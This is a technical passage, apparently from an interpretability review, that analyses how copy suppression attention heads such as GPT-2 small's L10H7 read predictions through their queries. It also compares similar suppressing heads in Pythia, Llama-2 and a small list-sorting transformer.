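The first MLP contributes most on the key side. All ten plotted terms had a name mover head on the query side, L9H9 in eight and L9H6 in two.

They then split each term again, separating the part of the query along W_U[IO] from the perpendicular part, and the part of the key along the first MLP's output from the rest. The simple copy suppression account, in which an unembedding vector in the query matches an effective embedding in the key, covers only the terms that combine the W_U[IO] part of the query with the MLP-output part of the key. Two of the ten terms in the second plot were of this kind, one for each name mover. The other eight used the perpendicular part of the query, and four of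 those also used the part of the key that was not along the first MLP's output.

For both name movers, the part perpendicular to W_U[IO] contributed slightly more than the part along it. McDougall and colleagues call this result unfortunate, since it is evidence against the simplest version of their account.

As an invented example of what "slightly more" means for attention, suppose the name movers supply all of Δs, which equals 2 after the division by 8, with 0.9 from the part along W_U[IO] and 1.1 from the perpendicular part. " John" then gets 7.4 times as much attention as " Mary" with both parts, 2.5 times as much with only the part along W_U[IO], and 3 times as much with only the perpendicular part. Either part alone would make the head attend more to the right name.

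The correlation on ordinary text left open whether the perpendicular part of the query carries information about the prediction. In the IOI task, much of that part comes from the same heads that write the prediction, and it favours one name over the other. A general signal for names would raise the scores of " John" and " Mary" similarly and largely cancel in Δs. So at least some of the perpendicular part depends on which name the model is predicting.

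The proportions may differ for other words. The query projection ablation on OpenWebText failed most often on capitalised words, which suggests that the unembedding direction captures least of the query for names. A similar breakdown for words like " love" or " cocaine" could show a larger share along W_U[T].

The breakdown also depends on choosing W_U[IO] in advance. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, instead chose directions from the weights of the head that reads the signal. The singular value decomposition writes that head's W_QK, with the biases included, as a sum of 64 pairs of directions, with one direction in each pair for the query and one for the key. The attention score is the sum of the 64 pairs' contributions. On IOI sentences in GPT-2 small, 20 or fewer pairs usually accounted for a score, and often only two or three did.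 Franco and Crovella then credited each earlier head according to how much it wrote along those pairs' directions.

They adopted this method because most earlier heads write something into every later head's query, so a full list of contributions does little to show which ones matter. The method also needs only one normal run of the model, so later heads cannot react to an edit. The version they tested traces the outputs of attention heads but not those of MLPs, and it covers only cases where a head gives more than half of its attention to a single source.

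### Adding and removing the predicted name's direction

The breakdown of Δs is a calculation on scores. To check that the head's attention behaves in the same way, McDougall and colleagues changed the query directly. They copied the residual stream just before a negative head, added a multiple s of some vector v to the copy, and let the head compute its query from the result. The keys and values still came from the original stream. They used three choices of v:

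- the whole output of L9H9
- the part of that output along W_U[IO]
- the part at right angles to W_U[IO]

In all three cases, the negative heads attended more to the IO name as s increased. The part along W_U[IO] and the perpendicular part can therefore each increase attention to " John" on their own. The result held whether the researchers added the vector before or after the rescaling step, and whether or not they kept the rescaling factor fixed.

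With the factor fixed, the score for the IO name is

(q + sv)ᵀ W_QK k_IO = qᵀ W_QK k_IO + s · vᵀ W_QK k_IO

The slope, vᵀ W_QK k_IO, is the quantity the breakdown already measured for L9H9, but for the IO name alone instead of the difference between two names. The experiment is therefore not independent evidence about the size of the two parts. It does show that the calculation still holds with softmax and rescaling, which the linear breakdown ignores. McDougall and colleagues report the signs of the slopes but not their values, so the comparison between the two parts still relies on Δs.

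L9H9's output makes the backup heads attend less to the IO name, so the researchers expected a downward slope for every choice of v, but the part along W_U[IO] did not produce one. The upward slope for the negative heads is more informative because not every head that responds to the name movers responds to the W_U[IO] direction.

McDougall and colleagues also removed parts of the name movers' output from the later heads' queries, leaving either only the part along W_U[IO] or only the part perpendicular to it. They kept the rescaling factor at its original value. They made the same edit to the output of L10H7, because L11H10 reads that too. For each later head, they compared its contribution to the logit difference between IO and S before and after the edit.

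Removing the part of the name movers' output along W_U[IO] had little effect on most backup heads, so these heads must depend mainly on something else in that output. For the negative heads, McDougall and colleagues conclude that the name movers control copy suppression "only partly through the unembedding direction". They plot the individual heads, but the text gives no numbers for L10H7 or L11H10.

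This conclusion seems to conflict with their claim that the name movers fully explain the negative heads' behaviour, but both can be nearly true. Replacing the name movers' entire output removed almost all of the preference for IO, so most of the signal comes from those heads. Splitting the output showed that only one of the signal's two parts lies along the direction that defines the model's prediction in the logit lens. The evidence therefore supports the claim that L10H7 depends on the heads that predict " John", but not the narrower claim that it finds " John" by reading W_U[" John"] alone. "Fully" is also slightly too strong for L10H7, because a preference of 0.08 remained after the replacement.

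### How L10H7 changes the query of L11H10

L10H7's output becomes part of L11H10's query. Because L10H7 writes roughly opposite to the unembedding vector of the token it suppresses, the residual stream that reaches layer 11 predicts that token less strongly, and L11H10 attends to the token less.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that L10H7 lowers the logit of " love" by 1 and L11H10 lowers it by another 0.3. If L11H10 didn't receive L10H7's output, its query would contain the original, stronger prediction, and it might lower the logit by 0.8. The two heads would then lower the logit by 1.8 instead of 1.3, which is too much on average for a model trained with both heads.

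This effect explains the earlier result on ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues found that ablating all of L10H7's indirect routes raised the loss by 0.0016, but by only 0.0008 if they left the route through L11H10 intact. To their surprise, keeping that route made little difference to the KL divergence.

The link also suggests part of what L11H10 reads. Ablating L10H7's output showed that much of what it writes to the logits lies along the unembedding vector of the token it attends to. If that output weakens L11H10's response, part of L11H10's query probably lies along the unembedding direction. This evidence is indirect, because L10H7 also writes in other directions.

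Ahmad and colleagues found the same link in the IOI task. L11H10 was the only one of their ten heads whose response to the name movers was too curved for a straight line to fit well. The line explained only 41% of the variation. They suspected L10H7 was the cause, since it was free to react when they changed the name movers and its own response was strongly curved. When they also controlled L10H7's output, the line explained 97% of the variation, and L11H10's slope became nearly four times as steep, changing from −0.07 to −0.27. No other head changed nearly as much. They conclude that L11H10 reads the name movers largely through L10H7.

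This makes the replacement experiment for L11H10 harder to interpret. L11H10's preference for IO fell to 0.0006 when it received the name movers' output from unrelated sentences. But in a normal run, part of the name movers' influence reaches L11H10 only after L10H7 has weakened the prediction, and replacing only their direct input to L11H10 can't measure that indirect influence.

Because the negative heads depend on the name movers, they also contribute to self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for the removal of an earlier one. If the name movers stop predicting " John", L10H7 and L11H10 have less to suppress, so they oppose " John" less. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total compensation by later components.

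They attribute nearly all of this 39% to copy suppression, reasoning that the name movers entirely control the negative heads. But only part of that control runs through W_U[IO], so the figure measures how much the two heads compensate, not how much of the compensation comes from detecting the prediction along that direction. Ahmad and colleagues add that "repair" is a misleading name for this compensation because L10H7 already suppresses " John" in the normal model, and removing the name movers only lifts that suppression.

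## Finding what else the query reads

Part of L10H7's query points towards the predicted token's unembedding vector, but McDougall and colleagues aren't sure what the rest represents. In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, they leave the head's other input variables for future work.

L10H7 compresses its query input to 64 numbers, so at most 64 of the perpendicular component's 767 dimensions can affect its attention. This narrows the search for what else the query reads.

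Two perpendicular directions in the residual stream can also produce the same lower-dimensional query vector. Suppose, in a toy model with a two-dimensional stream, that the unembedding vector of " love" is (1, 0) and the head reads only the sum of the two numbers. A query input of (3, 2) then becomes 5, with 3 from the unembedding direction and 2 from the perpendicular one, and the rest of the head receives only the total. The perpendicular component might therefore carry different information from the unembedding component, or the same information in another direction. Passing both components through W_Q and measuring the angle between the results would help to tell which, but the paper doesn't report this.

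Directions outside W_U[T] may also be related to predictions, because the 50,257 unembedding vectors can combine to form practically any direction in 768 dimensions. Some of what the projection deletes may be predictions of other tokens, most likely other forms of the same word.

### Related word forms

On ordinary text, L10H7 often suppresses a close variant, or relative, of the source token more than the source itself. The source was in the top ten but not first in 42% of pairs, and a relative came first in 90% of those. If both shares refer to the same set of pairs, these cases make up about 38% of all pairs, while the source came first in about 36%.

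McDougall and colleagues also count words with a shared root, such as "drive" and "driver", and fragments such as "keley" as relatives. They give four examples:

| Text before the prediction | Source token | Wrong prediction | Actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "America's private prisons ... the biggest private" | " prisons" | " prison" | "-" |
| "SteamVR ... Valve's alternate" | "VR" | " VR" | " reality" |
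| "Berkeley to offer course ... university of" | "keley" | " Berkeley" | " California" |
| "Wrap up the salmon fillets in the foil, carefully" | " Wrap" | " wrapping" | " sealing" |

Overlap between the vectors of related words explains only part of this. If the head wrote exactly opposite to the unembedding vector of " prisons", and the two words' vectors had equal lengths and the average cosine similarity of 0.520, lowering " prisons" by 1 would lower " prison" by only 0.52. For " prison" to be lowered more than " prisons", its vector would have to be nearly twice as long. The head's output therefore probably also lowers the related words directly. McDougall and colleagues also conclude that similarity "isn't the whole story" and suggest that the head suppresses a family of related tokens.

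All of this describes the head's output. The pairs were sampled by how much attention the source received, regardless of what the model was predicting. If the model predicts " prisons", the head could attend to " prisons" and lower " prison" even more, though the query matched only the predicted token itself. The query matches a related token only if the model predicts " prison" and the head attends to " prisons". The four examples are of this kind, but the paper doesn't report how common such cases are.

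When the query matches related tokens, projecting it onto the attended token's unembedding vector understates how well the unembedding account explains the attention. Suppose the model is predicting " prison", with a strength of 5 along W_U[" prison"], and the text contains only " prisons". At a similarity of 0.520 between the two tokens' unembedding vectors, the projection keeps 2.6 along W_U[" prisons"]. Suppose also that each unit of " prison" in the query adds 0.8 to the score of " prisons" as a source, and each unit of " prisons" adds 1. The projection then lowers the score from 4 to 2.6. If a beginning-of-text token has a score of 4 and five other tokens have a score of 0, attention to " prisons" falls from 48% to 18%. The projection removes most of the attention even though the query in this invented case contains only one token's unembedding vector.

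The improved query projection kept the directions of all related tokens, but it also used fitted scales and biases, which make it hard to tell how much those directions contributed. Running the wider projection without the fitted scales and biases would isolate the effect of word forms. A control with the same number of unrelated tokens would show how much improvement comes from widening the projection alone.

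A second test, which needs only the weights, would delete the diagonal entry from each row of the table M and check where the token's relatives rank among the remaining entries. If relatives usually rank first, as " prisons" might in the row for " prison", the query for a word also finds its variants. Even then, the worst failures of the improved projection would be unexplained, because they remained after the projection included the relatives.

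### Names and capitalised words

Most of those remaining failures involved capitalised words, so the query may also carry a broad signal that a name comes next. That signal could matter a great deal even though it doesn't specify which name.

Suppose the model is predicting " Beijing", and the text contains " Beijing", " Boston", a beginning-of-text token with a score of 4, and four other tokens with scores of 0. Both names also start at 0. The specific prediction adds 3 to the score of " Beijing", and the broad signal adds 2 to both names. " Beijing" then gets 69% of the attention and " Boston" 3%. Without the broad signal, " Beijing" gets only 25%, because its score is below that of the beginning-of-text token, where the head's attention rests by default.

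This would explain why the unembedding direction alone is too weak for names in particular. But it can't be the whole explanation, because on IOI sentences the perpendicular component also favoured the right name over the wrong one. The experiment can't rule out a broad signal alongside a specific one, because it compares two names and never a name with an ordinary word.

The failure counts also don't show whether the signal concerns names or capital letters. The fragment "keley" is part of a name but has no capital, and " Wrap" in the recipe has a capital but isn't a name. McDougall and colleagues classified the attended words by capital letters, so counting names could give different results.

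To decide, one could take positions where the model is predicting a name and compute the score that the perpendicular component gives to every source in the text. A broad signal would raise the scores of other names as well as the predicted one. Repeating the calculation where the model is predicting an ordinary word would show whether the signal depends on the prediction. If names' scores still rise as much, the head favors names whatever the model is predicting, which has little to do with detecting what comes next.

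### A copy of the source token's own representation

When an earlier head copies " love" forward to " and", it reads the residual stream at " love", which contains the token's effective embedding. Part of its output at " and" raises the logit of " love". Another part could copy the effective embedding in directions that hardly affect the logit. L10H7 would then find " love" by matching this copy with the same representation in the key.

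The weights provide some support for this explanation. When queries were made from a token's own representation, that token had a median rank between 64 and 79 as a source. The explanation also fits the finding that the name movers write both the unembedding and perpendicular parts of the query.

However, the unembedding vector gave a median rank of 1, so the head matches a prediction much better than a copy. The copy would also have to pass through the earlier head's W_OV, which can carry only 64 independent directions. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the effective embedding remains after that step.

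A head that matched ordinary representations would also tend to attend from " and" to earlier uses of " and", which wouldn't help it suppress " love". Copied representations might avoid this if the earlier heads write them in directions that the current token's representation doesn't use, but then the copies would no longer closely resemble the vectors in the weight test.

Repeating the experiment that added multiples of L9H9's output to L10H7's query, this time with multiples of the IO name's effective embedding after removing its part along W_U[IO], could test this explanation. If attention to the IO name rose, the head could use a copy of this kind. Adding the corresponding vector for an unrelated name would show whether the effect was specific.

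That result would show only that the head can respond. To test whether the name movers supply such a copy, one would project the part of their real output perpendicular to W_U[IO] onto the same vector and measure how much of the preference for the IO name remains. The context-free residual state would be a sensible second choice for the vector, since it matched L10H7's keys better than the effective embedding did.

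### A prediction that hasn't reached the logits

The layer 10 MLP and all of layer 11 add to the residual stream after L10H7 reads it. The logit lens skips these later steps, so at the input to L10H7 it shows a prediction only if an earlier component has already written it along an unembedding vector. The stream might also represent the prediction less directly, such as with a direction for "the city this article is about", which a later MLP turns into a higher logit for " Beijing". L10H7 could read that direction before the MLP does.

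McDougall and colleagues cite several studies finding that language models refine their predictions layer by layer, with the state at a middle layer partly approximating the output. So it's reasonable to expect some unfinished predictions at layer 10, but the paper doesn't test whether L10H7 reads them.

The logit-lens filter's 95.2% score is mild evidence against this possibility, because it means the head rarely has a large effect through a token that the lens ranks low. But the same prediction could be present in both forms. An earlier head might raise the logit of " Beijing" a little and also write the less direct signal, and the filter would then keep " Beijing" whichever form L10H7 used.

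A better test would use positions where the tuned lens and the logit lens disagree about the prediction. The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) adds a linear map for each layer, trained so that the reading at that layer matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The relevant tokens are those in the text that the tuned lens ranks highly at the input to L10H7 but the logit lens doesn't. If L10H7 attends to these tokens more than to others with similar logit-lens scores, its query contains information about predictions that later layers have yet to finish.

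The tuned lens imitates the model's final output, which includes the suppression by L10H7 and L11H10. A token that these heads push down would therefore look less likely in the lens's reading than it was before they acted. Training the lens on a model with both heads' outputs replaced by their averages would remove most of this problem.

### Methods that could name the directions

Each of these tests starts with a guess about what the query contains. Other methods search the head's weights or the residual stream for the directions that matter, without starting from a guess.

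#### Singular vectors of W_QK

The singular value decomposition that Franco and Crovella used splits the attention score into 64 terms:

s = Σ σᵢ (q · uᵢ)(vᵢ · k)

Each uᵢ is a direction in the query input, each vᵢ is a direction in the key input, and σᵢ is the strength of their link. For L10H7, one could compute these terms twice on the same text, once for the part of the query along W_U[T] and once for the perpendicular component. If the same few pairs accounted for both parts, the perpendicular component would probably be a second version of the prediction, as in the toy model that reads only a sum. Different pairs would suggest a separate signal.

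Individual pairs may be hard to interpret, though. L10H7 matches about 48,100 tokens to themselves through only 64 pairs, so each pair has to help match many tokens, and " love" must correspond to a combination of pairs. The decomposition also forces the directions to be at right angles, but the features the model learned don't have to be, so it can spread one feature over several pairs or mix several features in one pair.

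Franco and Crovella studied IOI sentences in GPT-2 small, but they don't appear to have isolated what L10H7's query reads on ordinary text. Their threshold, which requires half the attention to be on one source, would also exclude many relevant cases, since L10H7's two most attended words averaged only 21% each where the head helped most. Applying the formula to every source would avoid the threshold.

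#### Overlap between heads

A second approach compares the directions that an earlier head can write with those that L10H7's query can read. Each set of directions forms a 64-dimensional subspace. The projection kernel, used in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, sums the squared cosines of the principal angles between two subspaces. The total is 64 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal, and two random ones in a 768-dimensional stream would average about 5.3 (64 × 64 / 768). Earlier heads with high values would be well placed to supply the query.

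Ahmad and colleagues, among others, have already applied measures of this kind to L10H7. But these measures give a single number for each pair of heads, which isn't enough to tell whether the link from L9H9 carries the unembedding vector of " John" or something else about him.

One could answer that by splitting the vector that a name mover writes into its part along the copied name's unembedding vector and the remainder, then rebuilding the table of 141 names from each. If the remainder still gave a median rank near 1, copying heads would be sending L10H7 a second token-specific signal, and the result wouldn't depend on any particular sentence. Repeating the test for ordinary words and other copying heads would show whether names are a special case.

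#### Sparse features

*All's Fair in Love and Love* suggests sparse autoencoders for finding what else the head uses. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite each residual stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each direction, called a feature, stands for something they can name. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing didn't use them in the project.

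With features on both sides, the attention score splits into one term for each pair:

s = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (dᵢᵀ W_QK eⱼ)

Here aᵢ is how strongly query feature dᵢ is active at the destination, and bⱼ is how strongly key feature eⱼ is active at the source. The equation is exact only if the query and key each also have an error term for whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. With 50 active features each for the query and key, there would be 2,500 terms. If a few of them made up most of the score, a researcher could check whether the query features involved represented "the next word is Beijing", "a name comes next" or "an earlier head has copied Beijing".

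The error term may contain part of L10H7's query. A standard autoencoder learns to reproduce the whole 768-dimensional vector, so its dictionary may omit a signal that matters to this head but has a small norm. Training the dictionary to reproduce the head's attention scores instead of the residual stream would make it keep what the head reads.

Lee and colleagues' contrastive method is another way to split attention scores into features. No published study appears to have applied either approach to L10H7's query.

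Such a list of terms would still need to be checked by experiment, because a query feature can add the same large amount to every source's score without changing where the head attends. The experiment would remove the feature from the query and check whether the predicted token's score falls relative to the other sources, then add the feature back and check whether that score rises again.

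## Checking other models for the same query signal

An attention head can lower the score of a repeated token without detecting that the model is about to predict it. A head that suppresses whatever it attends to will look like a copy suppression head whenever it attends to the right word, even if it does so for another reason. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", a head might attend to " Adobe" because it favours names. Its attention and output would be the same as L10H7's, and only its query would differ.

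To show that a suppressing head in another model detects predictions, researchers would need to establish three things:

1. **Position.** The head is in a later layer than the components that make the prediction. Heads in the same layer can't read one another's output.
2. **Match.** The head's query responds to the unembedding vector of the predicted token, either in the weights or when researchers add that vector to the query.
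3. **Dependence.** The head attends less to the earlier token when researchers remove the prediction and leave the text unchanged. Deleting the word from the text is no substitute, because that removes the source as well.

L10H7 meets the first criterion and much of the other two. The evidence from other models is thinner:

| Model | After the copying heads? | Query matches the unembedding? | Attention falls without the prediction? |
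|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, L10H7 | Yes | Yes in the weights, partly on text | Yes, on IOI sentences |
| GPT-2 Medium, two heads | Not established | Yes in the weights | Not tested |
| Pythia, several sizes | Not established | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama-2 7B and 13B, one head each | Probably | Not tested | Not tested |
| One-layer list sorter | No | No, the query holds the current number | No earlier prediction to remove |
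| Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B, IOI sentences | Probably | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pythia-6.9B, false statements | Not established | Not tested | Not tested |

### GPT-2 Medium

In the 2023 version of their paper, McDougall and colleagues repeated the rank test of L10H7's weights on every head in GPT-2 Medium, a larger model with 24 layers of 16 heads. They also measured how much each head's output raised or lowered the right name on IOI sentences. The two heads that stood out most in the rank test were among the three that lowered the right name the most.

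This agreement is informative because the rank test uses only the weights that determine attention, while the IOI measurement uses only the head's output on text. If two of the 384 heads were picked at random, the chance that both would be among the three most negative is about 1 in 24,500. A fairer comparison picks only from the 128 heads in the last eight layers, since late heads tend to affect the output directly, and the chance is still only about 1 in 2,700.

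So at least one other model probably has heads whose queries match predictions. But the search missed one of the three most negative heads. That head might find the predicted name through directions other than the unembedding vector, as L10H7 partly does, or might not detect predictions at all.

The search also covers only the weights. In GPT-2 small, the match was much better in the weights than on text, and the same could be true of GPT-2 Medium. McDougall and colleagues describe no control with effective embeddings on both sides for GPT-2 Medium, which also has tied embeddings. A head that only matched repeated tokens probably wouldn't have stood out, though, since the duplicate token head in GPT-2 small did badly with unembedding queries.

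### Pythia and the worry about tied embeddings

McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in Pythia, but it was weaker than in GPT-2 small. Pythia is EleutherAI's family of language models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Unlike GPT-2, these models have separate embedding and unembedding matrices. EleutherAI also trained them without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

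Heads can suppress copies without tied embeddings, though tying may make these heads stronger. The strongest negative heads McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 small and a set of GPT models from Stanford, all of which have tied embeddings.

The Pythia result leaves open whether tying explains L10H7's match in the weights, because McDougall and colleagues identified the Pythia heads by their effect on the output, not by what their queries respond to. Running the rank test on these heads would be a cleaner check than the original. Pythia learns separate embedding and unembedding vectors for a token such as " love", so a strong diagonal with unembedding queries couldn't come from a shared matrix.

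### Anti-induction

Induction heads continue repeated passages. Suppose a text of random words includes " lamp river seven" and later repeats " lamp river". An induction head attends to " seven", the word that followed " lamp river" the first time, and raises its score. In 2022, while studying induction heads, Olsson and colleagues also found heads that attend to the same word but lower its score, which McDougall and colleagues call anti-induction.

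There are two ways a head could do this:

- **Matching the passage.** The query holds the current word, " river", and the key at " seven" records that the word before it was " river". The head doesn't need a prediction.
- **Copy suppression.** Induction heads in earlier layers predict " seven", the query holds that prediction, and the key identifies the word as " seven".

On repeated random words, both methods direct attention to the same position and lower the same score, so anti-induction alone can't show that a head detects predictions.

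McDougall and colleagues compared two scores for heads in GPT, Pythia and SoLU models (small research models named after their activation function). The first measured how much a head suppressed the correct token on repeated random sequences, and the second how much it suppressed the right name on IOI sentences. Among heads that scored above zero on both, the two scores were strongly correlated. L10H7 ranked above every other head on both. McDougall and colleagues also report copy suppression heads in models as large as Pythia-6B.

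Comparing the two tasks gives more evidence about the query than either task alone. In the IOI sentence "John and Mary went to the shop, and Mary handed the milk to", the earlier " to" comes before " the", so a head that matched passages would attend to " the" rather than " John". Random sequences have no names or grammar, so a head that favoured names would have no names to attend to. A head that does well on both tasks must use something they share, and the obvious candidate is the token that earlier layers predict from the text. This is good indirect evidence that L10H7 reads predictions, and the same reasoning applies to other heads with high scores on both tasks.

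The correlation is weaker evidence. It holds only where both scores are positive, and a head could score highly on both tasks just because its outputs are large. The scores also measure the head's output, so they don't show what caused its attention.

In the 2024 version, McDougall and colleagues replaced the IOI score with one from ordinary text. They took positions in OpenWebText where the logit lens's top prediction was a token already in the text, and measured how much each head reduced the prediction of that token by attending to it. No head suppressed on this test and promoted on repeated random sequences, or the reverse, but some heads suppressed on only one of the two. A head that suppresses on repeated random sequences but not on ordinary text may well be matching passages. The main text calls copy suppression and anti-induction "consequences of the same core algorithm", which seems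 right for heads that score highly on both tests but too broad for anti-induction in general.

Choosing positions by the model's prediction makes this a more direct test of the query, but it doesn't compare them with positions where the same word is in the text and the model isn't predicting it. A head that always attended to certain words would therefore also pass.

### Llama-2

McDougall and colleagues repeated the ordinary-text measurement on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-2 language model. L26H28 in the 7B model and L30H24 in the 13B model were the heads that most clearly combined copy suppression and anti-induction. Both come late in their models, which have 32 and 40 layers, so they probably follow many of the heads that copy words forward.

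The heads in the other models had much smaller effects on the logits than the strongest heads in GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues suggest that models with more heads spread the same behaviour across them, which is plausible because Llama-2 7B has 1,024 heads and GPT-2 small has 144. Adding up the suppression from all heads in each model and comparing the totals would test this. The comparison would need to account for the scale of the logits, since lowering a logit by 0.5 matters less in a model whose logits vary more widely.

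McDougall and colleagues did not analyse the queries of either head, and write that they lack a mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in larger models. The IOI task is also less useful in larger models. On IOI sentences, the heads' direct effects in Llama-2 were smaller still, and the heads didn't divide into those that promote the right name and those that oppose it. McDougall and colleagues think these models may solve the task without attending directly to the right name.

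The best evidence that L10H7 depends on the prediction came from replacing the name movers' output on IOI sentences. If Llama-2 has no clear equivalent of those heads, researchers would have to find heads that copy words in ordinary text and remove their output there. The rank test would be easier to apply to other models because it needs only the weights and a suitable vector for each source token.

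### A suppressing head that can't read the prediction

In a very small model, a head can attend to the right token and suppress it without detecting a prediction. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a transformer with one layer, two attention heads and no MLP to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. The model reads the unsorted list, then writes the sorted list one number at a time. With a list of three numbers, the full sequence would be 8, 3, 5, a separator, then 3, 5, 8.

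When the model has just written 3, it has to find the smallest number in the list that is greater than 3, which here is 5. The query for 3 gives high attention scores to numbers slightly larger than 3, so the head attends mostly to 5. The output matrix then raises the output score of 5.

The two heads divided this work differently depending on the training data. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were about 4.7 apart on average, the heads handled different ranges of numbers. When Urdshals and Urdshals reduced the average gap to about 2.2 by removing lists with wide gaps, one head copied every number and the other's output matrix lowered the score of whatever that head attended to. Both heads had similar attention weights, so the suppressing head also attended to 5 and lowered its score.

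With a single layer, this head can't be responding to the prediction of 5, because that prediction doesn't exist until the heads have finished. The residual stream that both heads read at 3 contains only the embedding of 3 and its position, and each head finds 5 independently from that input. This isn't visible from the suppressing head's attention and output alone, which show only that it attends to the number the model is about to write and lowers that number's logit.

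Urdshals and Urdshals point out this difference from GPT-2, which they say makes it harder to argue that the suppressing head corrects an earlier head's error. The head's function also seems to differ. When they replaced its output with its average, accuracy didn't change, the loss rose slightly and the predictions became less certain. The head therefore makes the model slightly more confident, whereas L10H7 mostly makes GPT-2 small less confident.

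Here the query's content is clear, because the weights show which number each number attends to. This is suppression without detection of the token about to be predicted. Suppressing heads in deeper models may work differently, but this case shows why evidence from their attention and output isn't enough to establish detection.

### Heads that suppress the repeated name

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tracks how Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters handle IOI sentences over the course of training. Early on, all three models temporarily score the repeated name, S, above the correct one, IO. At its worst, after 2,000 training steps, the 160M model scores IO higher on only 32% of sentences. The models later recover, partly because they develop a head that lowers the score of S.

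Dahiya and Blondin found this head by replacing each head's output with an average in the fully trained model and choosing the one whose replacement most reduced the preference for the right name:

| Model | Head | Attention to the second mention of S | Drop in the IO–S logit difference when replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | L8H9 | 93% | 2.66 |
| Pythia 410M | L12H12 | 34% | 1.76 |
| Pythia 1B | L11H0 | 53% | 1.59 |

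These Pythia heads help the model on this task by attending to the wrong name, which is repeated, and suppressing it. L10H7 instead attends to the right name and suppresses it, because earlier layers predict that name. Dahiya and Blondin's selection method would miss a head like L10H7, since replacing it wouldn't reduce the model's preference for the right name.

The Pythia heads could still detect predictions if earlier layers were predicting S when the heads computed their queries. Applying the logit lens at the input to each head would show whether they were. There is some reason to doubt this in the trained models, because the 160M model prefers the right name on 78% of sentences even with L8H9's output replaced, although later heads may be partly responsible.

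The attention to the second mention of S is also hard to explain by the query alone. Both mentions are the same token, so a head that matched only the token's identity would score them about equally. In the 160M model, the second mention gets 93.4% of the attention, at least 14 times as much as the first, so its score must be at least 2.6 points higher. Something in the key must separate the two, such as closeness to the end of the sentence or a record that the name has already appeared. Only the second mention can carry such a record. A head that attended to names marked as repeated could suppress S without any information about what the model was predicting.

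Dahiya and Blondin ran one experiment on what the attention depends on, replacing the first MLP's output with its output on a matching sentence with a different name in place of the second S. Attention to the second mention fell from 93% to 68% in the 160M model, from 34% to 16% in the 410M model and from 53% to 28% in the 1B model.

This doesn't meet the dependence criterion, because the replacement also changes the source. In Pythia, the attention heads and the MLP in a layer run in parallel, so the first MLP reads only the embedding of the token at its own position. Its output therefore differs between the two sentences only at the second mention, where the replacement inserts information about another name. The head's key there no longer fully matches S, so attention could fall even if the query stayed the same.

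Dahiya and Blondin also isolated the direct connection from the first MLP to the suppressing head. It carried exactly none of the effect on attention, so they conclude that the influence passes through intermediate components. But if the connection they isolated leads into the query, the architecture guarantees a result of zero, because the MLP's output at the last word is the same in both sentences. That result wouldn't rule out a direct effect through the key.

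Their training results do bear on why suppressing heads form. At the worst point for the 160M model, copying heads were already pushing the model towards S, while L8H9 gave the second mention less than 1% of its attention. A thousand steps later, L8H9 gave the second mention 85%. This order fits McDougall and colleagues' theory that negative heads form to suppress naive copying, though Dahiya and Blondin say they can't tell whether copying makes suppression useful or the training data just produces the two in that order.

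Copying the trained head's weights into the model at its worst point raised the average IO–S logit difference from −0.75 to +0.85. Multiplying the untrained head's output by as much as 16 barely helped. So the early model's residual stream already contained a signal that the trained weights could use. That signal could be the prediction of S, which the early model rated above IO, or a record that S had appeared twice.

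One of Dahiya and Blondin's interventions could separate these possibilities. They replaced the copying heads' output at the last word with an average from sentences without a repeated name, and measured how the model's preference changed. The same replacement could be made in the trained models for a set of copying heads in layers before the suppressing head. Measuring the suppressing head's attention would then test directly whether it depends on those heads' output. The text would stay the same, so the record of repetition at the second mention would too.

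The study also covers two models of GPT-2 small's size that Stanford researchers trained independently. The suppressing head is L10H10 in one and L10H7 in the other. The suppressing head in OpenAI's GPT-2 small is also labelled L10H7, but heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, and the two behave differently. Replacing the output of Stanford's L10H7 on IOI sentences reduced the preference for the right name from 3.65 to 2.14, so this head helps the model on those sentences, unlike OpenAI's L10H7.

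### Suppressing statements whether true or false

*Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* tested GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B on prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can either repeat the false statement or give the answer it learned in training. The study focused on heads L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 and L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8 in Pythia-6.9B. All five favour the true answer.

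The experimenters multiplied these heads' attention to the false word by a factor α. GPT-2 gave the true answer on 412 of 10,000 prompts with normal attention and on 5,274 with α = 10. Changing randomly chosen heads in the same layers had no such effect at moderate values of α.

The heads might suppress words the model regards as false, or they might suppress whatever the text has just stated. To test this, the experimenters changed the false word in each prompt to the true one. If the heads targeted falsehoods, strengthening the heads should have made little difference. Instead, with α = 10, both models gave the true answer on less than 70% of prompts, and Pythia-6.9B often continued with "the" or "also". This result is the study's main evidence for general copy suppression.

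The experimenters multiplied attention weights that the model had already computed, which bypasses the query. The prompts also repeat most of a sentence word for word, so a head that matched earlier passages would attend to the same word as a head that detected predictions. The variants with different sentence structures don't distinguish the two methods either, because they keep the words just before the answer the same.

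The study suggests a way larger models may differ from GPT-2 small. In Pythia-6.9B, the effect of some heads depended strongly on the kind of answer. L24H5, for example, favoured the false word when the answer was a place and the true one when it was a language. In GPT-2, the main heads also varied in strength with the kind of answer, but each consistently favoured either the true word or the false one. If the Pythia heads detect predictions, each may do so for only part of the vocabulary, whereas L10H7's weights match nearly all of it.

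However, the specialisation could come from the head's output matrix alone. The experimenters decomposed the heads' output matrices and found that the main directions for L20H18 corresponded to places and languages. Such a head could attend to every predicted word and still affect the scores of only some. Running the rank test separately for place names, languages and organisations would show whether the query is selective too.
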